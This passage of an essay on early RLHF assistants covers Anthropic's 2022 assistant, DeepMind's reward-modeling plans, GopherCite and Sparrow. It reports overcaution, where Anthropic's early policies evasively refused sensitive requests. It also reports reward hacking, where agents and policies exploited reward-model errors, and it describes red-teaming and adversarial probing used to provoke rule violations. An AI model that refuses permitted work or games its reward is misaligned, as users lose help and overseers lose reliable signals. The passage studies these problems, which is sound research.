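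A prompt this long uses up a good part of the text the model can take in at once and adds computation to every reply. Training the model on the 14 conversations is a poor substitute, as the researchers illustrated with counting. A model given the numbers 1 to 63 as a prompt will predict 64 next, but training it on the same list teaches it that texts tend to begin 1, 2, 3, so it won't predict 64 at the start of a new one.

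Their solution was *context distillation*, which trains a model to act as if the prompt were there. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here C is the prompt, X is a passage of text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The researchers put the prompt in front of many passages, half of them ordinary training text and half questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange. At each position they recorded the prompted 52B model's 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities. They then trained a model to give the same probabilities without the prompt, with all other tokens grouped into a 51st category. The loss is zero when the two sets of predictions match.

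Distillation lost little, since contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time. Anthropic started reinforcement learning from the distilled model, whereas OpenAI started from a supervised fine-tuned one. Anthropic soon dropped the distillation step. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reported that by December 2022 the team was starting from plain pretrained models, because reinforcement learning improved them so much more than distillation did.

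### When comparisons beat imitation

In the 2020 summarization work, training on comparisons had beaten imitation by a wide margin. Askell and colleagues wanted to know when to expect such gains. On nine datasets, they trained one set of models to imitate the better example in each pair and another to score the better example above the worse one.

Scoring models did much better than imitation on the three datasets where quality is a matter of degree, which cover summaries, sensible continuations of a story, and scenarios that people rank by how pleasant they are. Their lead tended to grow with model size. The other six datasets have right and wrong answers, such as whether a Python function passes its tests, and on these the two methods did about equally well. Part of the explanation for the difference is that imitation copies mediocre examples too, unless it is limited to the few best. The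 result for code may not generalize, because Anthropic's code models had already trained on so much Python that imitation was unusually strong. Karl Cobbe and colleagues had found an advantage for scoring on mathematics problems, with thousands of times less data.

The finding was a good reason to collect comparisons, because an assistant's replies usually vary in quality and are seldom simply right or wrong. Anthropic was testing a method it already knew, using the loss from the 2017 paper, though the finding could have led any lab to that method.

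Paying people to compare responses is expensive, so Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons available free on the web: 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers with different numbers of votes, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism. Anthropic called reward models "preference models" and this step *preference model pretraining*. It made later training on small datasets more efficient, at least for models above about a billion parameters. It helped even when the later data covered a quite different subject, such as when a model pretrained on Stack Exchange was then trained on summaries.

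When answer A had more votes than answer B, the researchers replaced that comparison with two new ones. In one, A with the label "GOOD" beat A with the label "BAD", and in the other, B with the label "BAD" beat B with the label "GOOD". This worked better than training the model to score A above B, even though it discarded some of the information. After 500 comparisons on a new task, this version was on average 5 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one, and after 5,000 it was 2 points ahead. A model that has learned Reddit's whole order of popularity may have to partly unlearn it before it can learn another, and a small experiment with invented symbols and scrambled rankings supported this explanation. Neither of OpenAI's assistants had such a stage, so Anthropic seems to have developed it independently.

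### Labeling by conversation

For the April 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to chat with a 52B model. A worker asked for help with any text-based task, the model gave two replies, and the worker picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from that reply and typically produced about four comparisons. In a separate task, called *red teaming*, workers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful reply.

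The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They recruited workers in the United States through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and hired others through Upwork. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers kept workers whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They did not select workers who agreed with their own choices, and agreement was only about 63%. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers had agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs after substantial training. Dario Amodei was an author of both papers, so Anthropic could draw on that earlier experience. It evidently chose to supervise its workers much less closely, hoping that a larger and more varied dataset would make up for the noise.

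The detailed instructions asked workers to check the model's facts and to be suspicious of any web address it gave. But the researchers did not expect much checking, and unlike WebGPT's labelers, the workers had no references to check. They often preferred replies with broken web addresses, and the reward model picked up the same weakness. On test pairs that Anthropic's researchers had written, it chose correctly 86% of the time, but its worst mistakes were all about honesty. In one, it strongly favoured a fluent but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections over an admission of ignorance.

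The comparisons came in three batches.

| Batch | What wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a reward model picking the best of several replies, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A succession of models trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 0 |

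In total, there were 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic published the helpfulness data and promised to release the rest. An outside audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), describes the dataset as the first open one built around helpfulness and harmlessness, aims that Google and Meta have since adopted in training Gemini and Llama 2. A lab with no former Anthropic staff could now train a similar reward model, as it could with OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons.

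### Retraining every week

The last batch of comparisons came from what Bai and colleagues call "online" training. As a policy improves, it soon writes replies unlike those people have compared, which makes the reward model's scores less reliable. So, roughly once a week for about five weeks, the researchers had crowdworkers talk to their newest RLHF models, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They used several models at a time to keep the replies varied.

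Choosing between good replies is harder than choosing between poor ones. The final reward model predicted the workers' choices 74% of the time on the base data, 70% on the rejection-sampling data and 67% on the online data.

The workers clearly preferred the online models to models trained on the first two batches, but the online models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. For a fairer comparison, the researchers used only helpfulness data and identical settings to train one policy from the 44,000 base comparisons and another from an even mixture, about 15,000 from each batch. Workers clearly preferred the policy from the mixture.

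The amount of data cannot explain that result. But a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which does not require weekly retraining, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from retraining. It does suggest that comparisons between good replies are more useful than the same number between mediocre ones. The researchers also thought the quality of their workers had probably improved during the project, which would have favoured the later batches.

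### Reinforcement learning with almost no penalty

As Bai and colleagues acknowledged, their reinforcement learning closely followed the 2020 summarization paper. They used PPO to train the policy on 137,000 prompts from the crowdworkers' conversations and another 369,000 generated by a language model that had been shown about ten good human examples. The policy wrote one reply to each prompt, and its reward was the reward model's score minus a KL penalty.

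They gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the deduction was typically below

$$0.001 \times 100 = 0.1$$

By the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer a reply that scores 0.1 higher only 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)), or 52.5%, of the time. With the weight of 0.02 that both OpenAI teams used, a divergence penalized by 0.1 here would instead be penalized by 2 points, equivalent to an 88% preference. With the 0.05 of the summarization work, the penalty would be 5 points, equivalent to a preference of more than 99%. Anthropic's researchers concluded that their penalty probably had a very minor effect for most of the training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

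A later experiment at OpenAI supports them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained policies against those smaller models. With a penalty for diverging from the starting model, the true score stopped changing earlier but was no better at any given divergence, so the penalty worked much like ending the training sooner. They add that this may depend on their settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, which slows drift from the starting model even without a penalty.

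The tiny weight suggests that Anthropic tuned its own training runs and did not copy OpenAI's settings. It did copy the practice of using the reward model's score directly as the reward. Bai and colleagues wrote that there was "no good reason" to do this, since punishing bad replies more heavily might improve the model's worst behaviour, but they did it for simplicity and because earlier work such as the summarization paper had. Their explanation suggests that Anthropic was not working in isolation, but it doesn't show whether they picked up the practice by reading that paper or by working on it.

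### How far the scores could be trusted

Crowdworkers can check whether a policy has really improved, but this is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also tried a cheaper test. They split the first two batches of comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. One model supplied the rewards while the policy trained, and the other only scored the results. Their scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the policy's apparent progress came from exploiting mistakes specific to that model. Larger reward models were more robust to this.

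The test can miss errors that the two reward models share, and they probably shared some because both learned from the same workers. When people judged the online models, the predicted scores were considerably too high. Much of the gap arose because the workers' conversations differed from the prompts the researchers had used to measure the scores.

For much of the training in these experiments, the reward also rose almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. When the policy changes by a small amount δ, the average reward changes roughly in proportion to δ, because the starting model has not been optimized for reward and there is no reason for it to be at a maximum. The divergence is zero at the start and can never be negative, so it grows roughly as δ². The gain in reward is therefore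 roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence.

A toy case shows the same relationship. A model gives a good reply (score 1) or a bad one (score 0) with equal probability. Training it to give the good reply 60% of the time adds 0.1 to the average score and produces a divergence of 0.020 from the original model. Raising the probability to 70% doubles the gain to 0.2 but roughly quadruples the divergence, to 0.082.

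Bai and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that most of RLHF makes small changes to a model. They suggested that it might mark the stage where training brings out behaviour the model already has, before it teaches new behaviour. They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward at a given divergence.

Later work has partly borne this out. Gao and colleagues found a roughly straight line for the scores of the reward model used in training, once the divergence was large. The true score behaved differently. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they fitted it with

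$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where α and β are constants for a given setup. This curve rises, flattens and then falls. So the straight line describes the number that the policy is trained to raise, and says much less about how good the replies are.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a limit on the true gain in a simplified model. Each possible reply has an independent quality, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. Then

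$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The simplified model produces the square root that Bai and colleagues guessed at, along with a second limit set by the data. With 160,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 12.7 even if every reply suited every prompt, and any divergence beyond that could add nothing. This figure doesn't predict the limit for Anthropic's assistant, because a real reward model can generalize from one reply to similar ones, which the simplified model rules out. It does show how slowly more data helps, since doubling the second limit requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power.

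### Gains for large models, losses for small ones

OpenAI had worried about an alignment tax, a loss of ability caused by alignment training. Bai and colleagues tested their models on standard benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense and reading, and found that models below roughly 10 billion parameters lost ability after RLHF. Without worked examples in the prompt, their 13B and 52B models did better after RLHF on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. With worked examples, they did about as well as before. The researchers called the gain an "alignment bonus" and warned that experiments on small models alone could have led to the wrong conclusion.

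Size may not fully explain the difference. All the comparisons came from conversations with 52B models, so small models learned from judgements of replies unlike their own. The format of the multiple-choice questions also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. The 175B InstructGPT lost ability under PPO until OpenAI mixed in ordinary text, so being large does not guarantee that a model's abilities will improve. On a test of Python programming, RLHF improved Anthropic's larger code models, but a prompt with a few sample conversations improved them slightly more. This fits the idea that RLHF mostly made existing ability easier to draw out.

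The researchers also compared the assistant with people. They hired professional writers on Upwork to compose good conversations, had the model write its own version of each final reply, and asked crowdworkers to choose between the two. To avoid favoring the model, they generated 17 replies and used the one that the reward model ranked in the middle. The assistant won about 57% of the time according to the paper's opening summary and 56% according to the detailed account, an unimportant difference of about seven Elo points. A version trained only for helpfulness won 51% of the time.

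The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers thought many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions". When they tested the assistant harder, it answered that five is greater than seven. After they pointed out that seven is five plus two, it gave a muddled answer that ended by calling five the smaller number.

### Why the assistant refused too much

Bai and colleagues measured how strongly helpfulness and harmlessness conflict by training reward models on 42,000 comparisons at a time, varying the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. Larger reward models did better on both at once. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter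 one.

Many of the early policies were nearly useless on sensitive subjects. They gave the same exaggerated reply to anything even slightly sensitive, and recommended therapy to anyone who expressed mild displeasure. Refusing is easier to learn than being helpful, since the model only has to recognise a risky request and say that it cannot answer. As a result, the policies' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the data, while their helpfulness scores still had room to rise.

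The way Anthropic collected the data made this worse. Red-teaming workers chose the more harmful reply at each turn and continued from there, so their conversations became more harmful as they went on. This helped show how badly the model could behave. But after the opening exchange, the data contained few examples of a good answer to a harmful request, such as explaining why the request is harmful or trying to talk the person out of it. The researchers called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator". The model learned from the comparisons what to avoid, but very little about what to do instead. As a partial remedy, the team used more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning, and it planned to have workers choose the best reply in future.

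Anthropic also tried screening requests before the model answered, by measuring how far the model's internal representation of a request lay from its representations of ordinary helpful requests. Given one harmful and one ordinary request, the method rated the harmful one as farther away about 85% of the time, and about 94% of the time after training on ten harmful examples.

Eight months later, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* attributed the assistant's evasiveness mainly to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests. It mentioned the practice of choosing the more harmful reply only as a possible further cause. If that practice was at fault, asking workers to choose the best reply would be enough, but if they thought a refusal was the safest answer, they would need instructions to prefer an explanation.

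Anthropic now instructed the workers evaluating replies to prefer a thoughtful reply over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The April method's lead in harmlessness over training for helpfulness alone then became much smaller. Anthropic had also changed the company that supplied its workers, but much of the original lead most likely came from refusing to engage. To train the new assistant, the team replaced human judgements of harm with those of a language model, which compared replies according to 16 written principles. People still judged helpfulness.

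## DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow

DeepMind published Sparrow in September 2022, after the other assistants had appeared, but its researchers had been writing about learning from human judgement for years. Some of them co-wrote the 2017 paper on Atari games and simulated robots. Two later papers described how they wanted to develop the method, and the first came out before OpenAI had applied it to text. These papers are the best evidence that DeepMind could have reached a language assistant independently.

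### A plan from 2018

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) splits the problem of getting an AI system to do what its user intends into two parts. A reward model learns what to achieve from the user's feedback, and an agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. This plan assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it.

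"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling", a 2018 DeepMind paper, acknowledged that judging an answer isn't always easier than producing one. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question takes about as much knowledge as giving it. The paper suggested also asking for an explanation, because people can usually check an explanation more easily than they can write one. Four years later, GopherCite, DeepMind's first language model trained with human feedback, applied much the same idea by attaching a quotation to every answer.

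Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modeling* for results that are too hard for anyone to judge unaided. One model, trained on human feedback, helps people judge the work of the next. If the task is to write a novel, for instance, an assistant model could summarize the plot and check the spelling for the person rating the book. The researchers left open whether the assistants' mistakes would add up from one model to the next.

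Leike and colleagues acknowledged that an agent might exploit its reward model. In an Atari experiment from the same year, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. Leike and colleagues also wanted well-behaved agents to cost no more and perform no worse than others, so that nobody had a reason to build badly behaved ones. OpenAI's researchers later had the same worry about an "alignment tax", the added cost or lost performance that comes with making a model well behaved.

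By 2021 large language models had changed what DeepMind's safety researchers thought urgent. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, pointed out that most earlier work on AI safety had imagined agents that act in the physical world, such as a cleaning robot. They argued for working on systems that only produce text, because these were improving fast and companies could deploy them quickly. Such systems were also probably easier to control and might be able to explain themselves. The paper's last author, Geoffrey Irving, had worked on OpenAI's 2019 paper before he joined DeepMind.

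Kenton and colleagues described learning a reward from human feedback as one way to specify what people want, but warned that the result would probably still be somewhat wrong. They noted that researchers had tried recursive reward modeling and similar proposals only in "toy domains". Neither the 2018 nor the 2021 paper explains how to train a language model on comparisons. OpenAI's summarization paper, released six months before the 2021 paper, does. So DeepMind probably didn't need OpenAI to suggest the goal, but it had good reason to use OpenAI's published method.

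### Answers with a quotation attached

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) presented GopherCite in March 2022 in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They built it from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind (2021) had announced three months earlier. GopherCite answers a question and backs the answer with a passage copied word for word from a web page.

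The system sends the user's question to Google Search unchanged, whereas WebGPT had learned to write its own queries and follow links. The language model then reads the top results one page at a time, with as much of each page as fits in its input, and writes several candidate answers. A reward model picks the best.

Each candidate is a single string of text, with markers around the claim, the page title and the quotation. While the model is writing the quotation, the software allows only words that continue a passage on the page, so it cannot misquote the page. Using a single string also made the task ordinary text prediction, so the researchers needed no separate component for extracting evidence.

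Raters saw a question with two answers, and for each answer they had two things to decide:

- **Plausible:** would this be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation?
- **Supported:** does the quotation convince you that the whole answer is true?

Raters had to mark an answer unsupported if they needed any extra information to be convinced or knew that the answer was false. They then chose the better answer or declared a tie. As with WebGPT, they did not have to do independent research. Menick and colleagues took training data only from raters who agreed with them on 85% of a test set. This filter was stricter than OpenAI's, while Anthropic let workers decide for themselves.

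### Training in rounds

The GopherCite team showed Gopher a few examples in a prompt, had it generate tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and asked raters which were good. They used the roughly 5,000 that passed for supervised fine-tuning. This avoided the cost of human demonstrations like WebGPT's, but it required a base model that could already produce some good answers when prompted, and it could teach the model only what it sometimes did already.

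The researchers fine-tuned the model for only 60 steps to keep its general ability and the variety of its answers. By then the largest model quoted perfectly about three-quarters of the time, even with the software's restriction switched off.

The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 33,242 comparisons. They also trained it to predict whether raters had marked an answer both supported and plausible. Like the raters, it received the quotation but not the whole page. The researchers trained the policy against this reward model with A2C, collected ratings of the improved model's answers, and repeated the process with the enlarged dataset. They did this four times for short factual questions and twice more for questions that need an explanation.

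Menick and colleagues added the KL divergence to the training loss as a separate term, weighted by α, with the A2C term weighted by 1 − α. OpenAI and Anthropic had instead deducted a KL penalty from the reward. Menick and colleagues took their setup, including A2C, from a DeepMind project earlier in 2022 on generating hostile questions to test language models. The choice of algorithm therefore mostly shows that DeepMind had its own code, and is little evidence of where the idea of training on comparisons came from.

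### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

The main tests used 115 short factual questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries, and 121 questions from ELI5, the Reddit forum that also supplied WebGPT's questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both supported and plausible.

| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
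| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best-of-64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with best-of-n (64 answers for Natural Questions, 16 for ELI5) | 74.8 | 66.9 |

GopherCite's headline scores were 80% on Natural Questions and 67% on ELI5. The human answers and evidence passages in the Natural Questions dataset scored 83.5%, and Gopher with only a prompt scored 42.1% on ELI5 at best.

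When the model gave a single answer, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on both question sets. Using a reward model to choose among many answers helped a good deal more than reinforcement learning did. With that selection in place, reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning on factual questions and better on explanations. In their summary of findings, Menick and colleagues wrote that supervised fine-tuning wins once a reward model picks the answers, as the WebGPT team had found, but this was not true of their own ELI5 results.

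The margins are small, and on Natural Questions the gap between 80.0% and 74.8% is six questions out of 115, with error bars of six or seven points on each side. The researchers suspected that reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied, as it does in WebGPT. They had also used more ELI5 questions than factual ones during that training, which could explain the split in results between the two kinds of question.

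Raters preferred GopherCite's best ELI5 answers to the top Reddit answers 42.9% of the time. Raters had preferred WebGPT's answers to Reddit's more often, but the two results aren't comparable because Menick and colleagues kept only questions whose top Reddit answer included a link, and those answers tend to be good.

GopherCite replied "I don't know" if even its best answer got a reward model score below a threshold. When it answered only about 70% of the questions, the share of good answers rose to over 90% on Natural Questions and over 80% on ELI5. The reward model's score was a better basis for deciding when to abstain than the probability the language model gave the answer. The Natural Questions figure is higher than the 83.5% for human reference answers, though those had to cover every question.

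### When a quotation supports something false

GopherCite did poorly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible but only 22.2% truthful and informative, close to the 21.2% for Gopher with a prompt. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it replied "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. It also said that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, citing a page on *Fahrenheit 451*.

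The raters' comments suggest that they knew these answers were false and were following the instructions as best they could. Menick and colleagues also saw a deeper difficulty. A true answer would have had nothing to quote, because no web page says that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings. A single quotation can also be cherry-picked, and it can rarely prove a negative. Showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher, for example, would require a list of every president's occupations. The researchers thought that a second model arguing against the first might help, an idea Irving had worked on since 2018.

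### Sparrow's 23 rules

Sparrow applies the method to conversation. Glaese and colleagues built it from Chinchilla, a newer DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher. They began, as Anthropic had, with a prompt showing a polite, well-informed assistant at work. To let the model search, they added two speakers to the dialogue, "Search Query" and "Search Result". When the model writes a line for "Search Query", the software sends it to Google and inserts up to 500 characters from a result as the "Search Result" line.

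Anthropic had relied on its crowdworkers' own sense of harm, whereas DeepMind wrote 23 rules. Some concern helpfulness, such as staying on topic and not repeating oneself. Others forbid threats, stereotypes, medical advice, or claims to have a body or feelings. The researchers wrote the helpfulness rules after observing the prompted model's mistakes. The model rarely said anything harmful unless provoked, so they based the harm rules on published lists of harms language models can cause, and consulted a company lawyer about legal, medical and financial advice.

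The raters lived in Britain, spoke English as their first language and had university degrees. They did two jobs. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and chose the best continuation, usually from four. Two of the four were shown with search evidence and two without, so the choices also trained the reward model on when to show evidence. The dialogue model wrote both the user's side of these conversations and its own. DeepMind collected about 50,000 of these comparisons and added 23,412 left over from GopherCite.

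In the other job, *adversarial probing*, a rater received one rule, tried to get the model to break it during an otherwise reasonable conversation, and then reported whether the model had broken it. This produced 14,576 conversations.

Glaese and colleagues tested whether assigning raters a specific rule helped them find violations. In about half of 1,078 conversations with the prompted model, raters tried to make it break one specific rule. In the rest, they tried to get it to say anything harmful, with the specific rules listed as examples. Raters were better at getting the model to break a rule when they were assigned it, especially the rule against financial advice, which few raters otherwise thought to target even though it was on the list.

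Other raters then checked the conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.53 on whether the model had broken a specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had been harmful in general. A classifier that received the text of each rule also did better than a single harm classifier trained on the same conversations. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, it picked out the violation 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the harm classifier. The general instruction was still useful, because at least 19 of the conversations it produced contained harms that no specific rule covered.

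### Choosing among eight answers

DeepMind trained separate reward models for preferences and for rules. The preference model uses the Bradley–Terry formula with a few additions. For example, each training comparison includes an answer from another conversation, so that the model learns to penalize off-topic replies. A single rule model covers every rule. Given a conversation and the text of one rule, it estimates the probability that Sparrow followed that rule.

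When a user writes something, Sparrow drafts four answers without searching. It also writes two search queries, takes two results from each, and drafts an answer from each result. The system scores all eight and shows the best. The score is the product of two numbers. The first is the probability that people would prefer the answer to one of average quality. The second is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities, meaning all of them multiplied together and then reduced by the 23rd root (if all 23 rules count):

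$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r} + e^{\bar r}} \times (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

Here r is the answer's preference score, r̄ is the average preference score, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the answer follows each rule.

Suppose answer A is 1 point above average, so that people would prefer it to an average answer 73% of the time. The rule model gives it a 95% chance of having followed each of 22 rules but only a 10% chance of having followed the last, say the one against medical advice. The geometric mean of these 23 probabilities is 0.86, so A's score is 0.73 × 0.86 = 0.63. Answer B is only 0.8 points above average, so people would prefer it to an average answer 69% of the time, but it has a 95% chance of having followed each rule. Its score is 0.69 × 0.95 = 0.66, which is higher than A's.

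But if A were 2 points above average, it would score 0.88 × 0.86 = 0.76, and the system would show it despite a 90% chance that it breaks a rule. With 23 rules in the average, one likely violation lowers the score by only about 9%. The formula weighs the rules against quality, so the system can show an attractive enough answer even if it breaks any one of them.

### Practising on itself

Drafting eight answers for every reply takes a lot of computation, so DeepMind also used reinforcement learning. Training started from a version of Chinchilla fine-tuned on replies that raters had preferred and conversations that broke no rule. Anthropic had fixed its prompts in advance, but DeepMind trained Sparrow with *self-play*, in which the model's own replies became part of later prompts. The model also wrote the user's messages, and conversations could grow to 12 turns.

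Some of these conversations opened with ELI5 questions, and some continued a real person's conversation from the middle. Others opened with a hostile question that Chinchilla wrote after the researchers gave it the start of a list headed, for instance, "medical" questions to ask an AI.

The reward for Sparrow's replies was the preference score plus the average rule score, both rescaled to a similar range, minus a small penalty for length. When the model wrote the user's messages, only the preference score counted. As in GopherCite, the KL divergence from the starting model was a separate term in the loss, here with a weight of 0.2. This weight isn't comparable to OpenAI's 0.02 because the rewards are on different scales. The researchers tried replacing A2C with a newer algorithm, V-MPO, but it took more compute and gave no significant gain.

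Five models had to fit in memory at once: the policy, the starting model, two preference models and the rule model. Chinchilla has 80 layers, so five full copies would have needed 400. Glaese and colleagues froze the bottom 64 layers, shared them among all five models, and gave each model its own top 16. This reduced the total to 64 + 5 × 16 = 144 layers, but it meant that training could change only the top fifth of the network.

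The researchers showed why the rule model was needed by removing parts of the training. When they rewarded only preference, raters liked the replies much more but could also get the model to break rules more often. Adding either the rule reward or the hostile questions reduced the violations, and adding both reduced them furthest.

### Eight percent and seventy-eight percent

When raters tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. The prompted model that the researchers started from broke the rules about three times as often, according to DeepMind's announcement of Sparrow, *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). The 8% covers 18 of the 23 rules, leaving out the four on helpfulness and the general rule against harm. The same raters judged whether they had succeeded.

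When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. Sparrow's advantage depends heavily on which baseline it is compared with.

| System | Supported and plausible | Answers rated |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Chinchilla, always searching | 61% | 1,983 |
| Prompted Chinchilla, choosing when to search | 70% | 174 |
| Prompted Chinchilla, best-of-8 | 71% | 345 |
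| Supervised fine-tuning, best-of-8 | 76% | 364 |
| Sparrow (reinforcement learning, best-of-8) | 78% | 220 |

DeepMind's announcement called this a big improvement, which is fair compared with the 61%. The gain is only 7 points over a prompted model that also had the reward models choosing among eight answers, and 2 points over a supervised fine-tuned model with the same help. With 220 ratings, the uncertainty on Sparrow's figure alone is nearly 5 points. As in WebGPT and GopherCite, choosing among several answers seems to account for much of the gain. The clearer evidence for reinforcement learning is that Sparrow combined high preference ratings with few broken rules better than any other version tested.

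Raters preferred Sparrow to the older GopherCite 63% of the time on the kind of question GopherCite answered. In this comparison, Sparrow always searched and chose among only 4 answers, while GopherCite chose among 16. The evidence supported the two systems' answers about equally well. Sparrow also agreed with raters more than 90% of the time about whether a reply needed evidence.

An answer that a quotation supports may still be false, so some of the researchers fact-checked 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the prompted model that couldn't search. They judged 63% of Sparrow's factual replies true, compared with 44% of the other model's. Around 80% of Sparrow's were either true or mostly true. The people in these conversations asked ordinary questions, and Glaese and colleagues warned that anyone trying to catch Sparrow in a mistake would find it easy.

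Training did not measurably reduce Sparrow's general abilities. Without search, it did as well as the prompted model on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional knowledge, and slightly better on TruthfulQA. Anthropic found a similar result for its larger models.

### What training did not fix, or made worse

Sparrow was no better than the baselines at following its rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues offered three possible reasons. Sparrow could often find a convincing web page to support medical claims or even stereotypes, because the researchers had not blocked forums. Many of the raters who compared replies had never worked on the rules and might have picked replies that broke them. The researchers had also collected less data for some of the rules, to protect raters from distress.

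Judging by their own counts, the shortage of data is a weak explanation. The rule model learned from 1,168 ratings on medical advice and 1,022 on legal advice, more than the 850 on staying on topic. It had only 517 on threats and 284 on sexual aggression, yet neither of those rules is among the five that failed to improve. The search results seem a better explanation for the medical failures, since a reply backed by a health website looks good to someone who is only comparing answers.

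The rules also apply to one conversation at a time, so they can't reveal a bias that appears only across many. For example, a model that never insults women scientists might still rarely mention them. To look for such biases, the researchers used BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. In its ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain enough information to answer, so the right reply is "I don't know". Reinforcement learning raised the average bias score on these questions from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories.

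The bias score combines how often the model answers when it should have abstained with how far those answers lean towards the stereotype, on a scale from −1 to 1. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions fell from 87% to 65% after training, so the error rate rose from 13% to 35%. Dividing the bias scores by the error rates gives a lean of about 0.38 before training and 0.29 after. This estimate is rough, because the scores are averages over categories, but it suggests that the model guessed much more often after training and that its guesses were no more prejudiced. The models in this test had five solved examples in the prompt, because without them the prompted model declined every question.

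This is nearly the reverse of what happened at Anthropic, where training for harmlessness made the assistant refuse too much. Sparrow's raters chose the most useful continuation of a conversation, and none of the 23 rules required the model to admit when it didn't know.

### Why DeepMind kept Sparrow in the lab

DeepMind's announcement called Sparrow "a research model and proof of concept", and Glaese and colleagues wrote that the rules would need considerable expansion and refinement before any real-world use. In an interview for VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Irving said the lab had held Sparrow back because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". Asked about commercial uses, he said, "We're not close to there."

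Irving also thought that settling the rules required outside experts and public participation, and shouldn't be left to DeepMind's researchers. Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist at CVS Health whom VentureBeat also interviewed, doubted that a fixed list would ever be enough. He expected it to miss rare cases and go out of date, and would have preferred rules that the system learned and adjusted. Irving's solution was to add more rules, arranged in a hierarchy with a few general ones at the top and detailed guidance on particular cases below.

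OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after DeepMind's announcement. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told the Swiss newspaper NZZ in the interview *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis* that he already knew such systems and had not expected ChatGPT to go viral. The Independent reported him as saying that Sparrow might have a private beta test in 2023. In March of that year, Axios still expected a wider release by the end of 2023, in *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023). Later that month, Google opened Bard, a chatbot that ran on a different model, to the public.

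## What the papers share, borrow and cite

All four systems have a reward model that learned from people's choices between outputs. The table compares the other main decisions their builders made.

| | WebGPT | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-3, up to 175B | GPT-3, up to 175B | Anthropic's own, up to 52B | Chinchilla, 70B |
| Source of prompts | ELI5 questions from Reddit, plus a few others | OpenAI's customers and labelers | Crowdworkers' conversations, plus prompts that a model wrote | ELI5 questions, people's conversations, hostile questions that a model wrote, self-play |
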